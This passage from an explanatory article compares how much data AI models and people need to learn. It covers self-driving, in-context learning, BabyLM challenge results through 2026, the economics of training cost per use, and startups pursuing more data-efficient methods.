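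The car's computer also limits the size of the network. Tesla's current hardware has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion 4-bit parameters, while the brain has thousands of times as many synapses. The essay suggests that developers have to make up for the small network with more driving data.

Byrnes thinks a fair comparison would still favour the brain. He argues that if a general learning algorithm could get 18 years' worth of experience from games and videos and then learn to drive in 30 hours, someone would have built a self-driving car that way, because it would be much easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done. The essay's writer replies that there is a 60% chance that a greatly enlarged version of the Atari agent EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving, though nobody has tested this.

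They also disagree about imagined practice. EfficientZero V2 beats the reference human in 15 of the 26 games after two hours of real play, but it practises far more inside its learned model of the game. Byrnes says such practice helps when real data are scarce but reveals little about how people learn, since a person replaying a memory has mostly stopped paying attention to the world. If imagined steps count as experience, current agents remain much less efficient than people.

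### Learning within a prompt

A pretrained model can learn some things from a single example. If a user explains an invented notation in the prompt, a good model can often use it straight away, without any change to its parameters. The model's attention layers combine the explanation with the question, which changes the internal values it uses to compute its answer. The LessWrong essay compares this to a child who can use the word "zebra" after hearing it once, because the child has already learned to recognise animals.

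Models' ability to learn from examples in a prompt weakens Patel's claim that they need many examples of everything new, but this ability depends on a large amount of earlier data. Olsson and colleagues found in 2022 that a mechanism needed for such learning develops only after a model has processed 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. The mechanism finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came next. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained on BabyLM's data, which read at most a billion words counting repeats, did not learn robustly from examples in a prompt.

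A model also loses what it learns from a prompt once the prompt is gone, unless a developer stores it or trains the model on it. Fast learning within a conversation therefore does not replace the slower learning that lets a person build up a skill over months. Patel's examples of expensive expert data mostly involve skills that require this slower learning.

### Training on a child's share of text

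BabyLM offers a more controlled comparison by limiting the amount of text and measuring what a model learns from it. The main English track, Strict, limits models to 100 million words of text and a billion words read, including repeats. Strict-Small allows a tenth of each. Entrants may choose their own texts. The standard collection for 2025 contained about 29 million words of conversation with children, along with children's stories, film subtitles, simple encyclopedia articles and other texts.

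One of the main tests, BLiMP, uses pairs of sentences such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. Other tests cover reading comprehension, everyday knowledge and keeping track of objects as someone moves them between boxes.

In the 2023 round, the design that the organisers recommended as a starting point was LTG-BERT, according to Wilcox (2025). Like BERT, it learns by filling in hidden words. GPT-BERT, which won both text tracks in 2024, as *BabyLM's First Constructions* (2025) reports, trains one network both to fill in hidden words and to predict the next one. Charpentier and colleagues used it as a baseline in 2025, along with a plainly trained GPT-2:

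| Model | Words in the collection | Average on language tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 baseline | 10 million | 49.1 |
| GPT-BERT baseline, best version | 10 million | 57.3 |
| AMLM, Strict-Small winner | 10 million | 58.3 |
| GPT-2 baseline | 100 million | 55.4 |
| Simple Diffusion, Strict winner | 100 million | 58.4 |
| GPT-BERT baseline, best version | 100 million | 63.0 |

GPT-BERT trained on 10 million words did better than GPT-2 trained on 100 million. This gives it a data-efficiency factor of more than 10 relative to GPT-2 on these tests, though the organisers describe the GPT-2 baseline as naive, and tuning that baseline better might reduce the factor. AMLM gained a further point by hiding the words that were hardest for the model to predict. No entry in the Strict track beat the previous year's winner on language tasks.

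The most popular approach was to present easier text first, as one might for a child, but it was again not among the most effective. New training objectives and architectures worked better. In the two text tracks, Charpentier and colleagues found no strong relationship between training computation and performance, unlike the year before.

Some models came close to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on BLiMP, although Meta trains its large Llama models on trillions of tokens. The same models scored below both Llama and people on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. An award-winning paper from the same workshop tested whether models notice unhelpful or irrelevant answers in conversation, and found that models trained on 100 million words did much worse than children.

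The gap between models and people thus depends on the skill. A model can learn much of English grammar from as many words as a child encounters, but that is not enough for it to understand language as well as a person does. Learning facts may also take more text than learning grammar, because a grammatical rule appears in thousands of sentences and a particular fact may appear in only one.

Adding images has not helped so far. No entry in the image track beat the organisers' baselines, and *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* announces that the track will no longer be a separate contest. The organisers supplied the images as numerical descriptions from another network, which may have limited the results, so they are weak evidence about what children learn from sight.

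### The 2026 round

The fourth BabyLM round adds a track for models that learn English, Dutch and Chinese from 100 million words in total. The organisers adjust the word counts for how much text each language needs to express the same content. They planned the workshop for late October 2026, so papers published before then cover only some of the round's results.

*Qwenfant* (Edman and Fraser, 2026) describes the multilingual entry that ranked first when they submitted it and scored 11 points above their baseline. They used a larger network, split the text into single characters, and had a language model summarise BabyLM's English text and translate it into Dutch and Chinese. As with other rewritten text, the result also depends on that model's training data.

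In the English Strict track, the best BLiMP score on the public leaderboard was 80.75% on 6 May, according to *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026). *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) describes a model that learns to split words while it learns to predict them. It averaged 53.7% on six tests, compared with 49.4% for a similar model with fixed splitting and 42.9% for guessing. On everyday knowledge it scored 55.4%, only about five points above chance.

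A separate contest for Chinese allowed 102 million words. *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (Song, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning team also trained its model to predict pinyin, the spelling of Chinese words in Latin letters. This gave the model information about pronunciation that is often missing from the characters.

### When one training run serves many users

A person who had to read every public computer program before writing one would never start work. A developer can afford this for a model, because the result serves many users at once. Patel argues that developers can therefore be extremely wasteful with data and still make a profit. In simple terms,

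cost per use = training cost / number of uses + running cost

Suppose teaching a model a skill costs $10 million. That adds 10 cents to each use if users need the skill 100 million times, but $10,000 if they need it 1,000 times.

Data efficiency therefore matters less for common office tasks than for rare ones. It also matters when no data exist, or when the work changes faster than a developer can collect new examples. Patel notes that a person can learn within hours to control an unfamiliar robot arm remotely, while millions of hours of demonstrations have not produced robots that can handle complex, open-ended work.

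The LessWrong essay similarly concludes that even if models remained 100 times less data-efficient than people, they could replace workers wherever data, training and running the model cost less than the wages saved. It adds that developers have had little reason to economise on text, because new web pages were cheaper than the extra computation needed to learn more from old ones. Part of the gap in data efficiency may therefore reflect prices rather than a limit of the technology.

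### Companies trying to close the gap

Several startups have raised money to develop methods that need much less data. Flapping Airplanes has raised $180 million from investors including Sequoia and Google's venture fund GV, and is considering new loss functions and replacements for gradient descent. Jerry Tworek, a former OpenAI researcher, founded Core Automation and wants to build models that need 100 times less data. That reduction would take a model from 36 trillion training tokens to 360 billion, which is still 1,800 times Patel's figure for a person.

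Sara Hooker and Sudip Roy, formerly of the AI company Cohere, announced $50 million for Adaption Labs in February 2026. Observer reports that they want models to keep learning from their users and are exploring ways to adapt the models without gradients. Neither Observer nor The Decoder reports a measured gain in data efficiency from any of the three companies.
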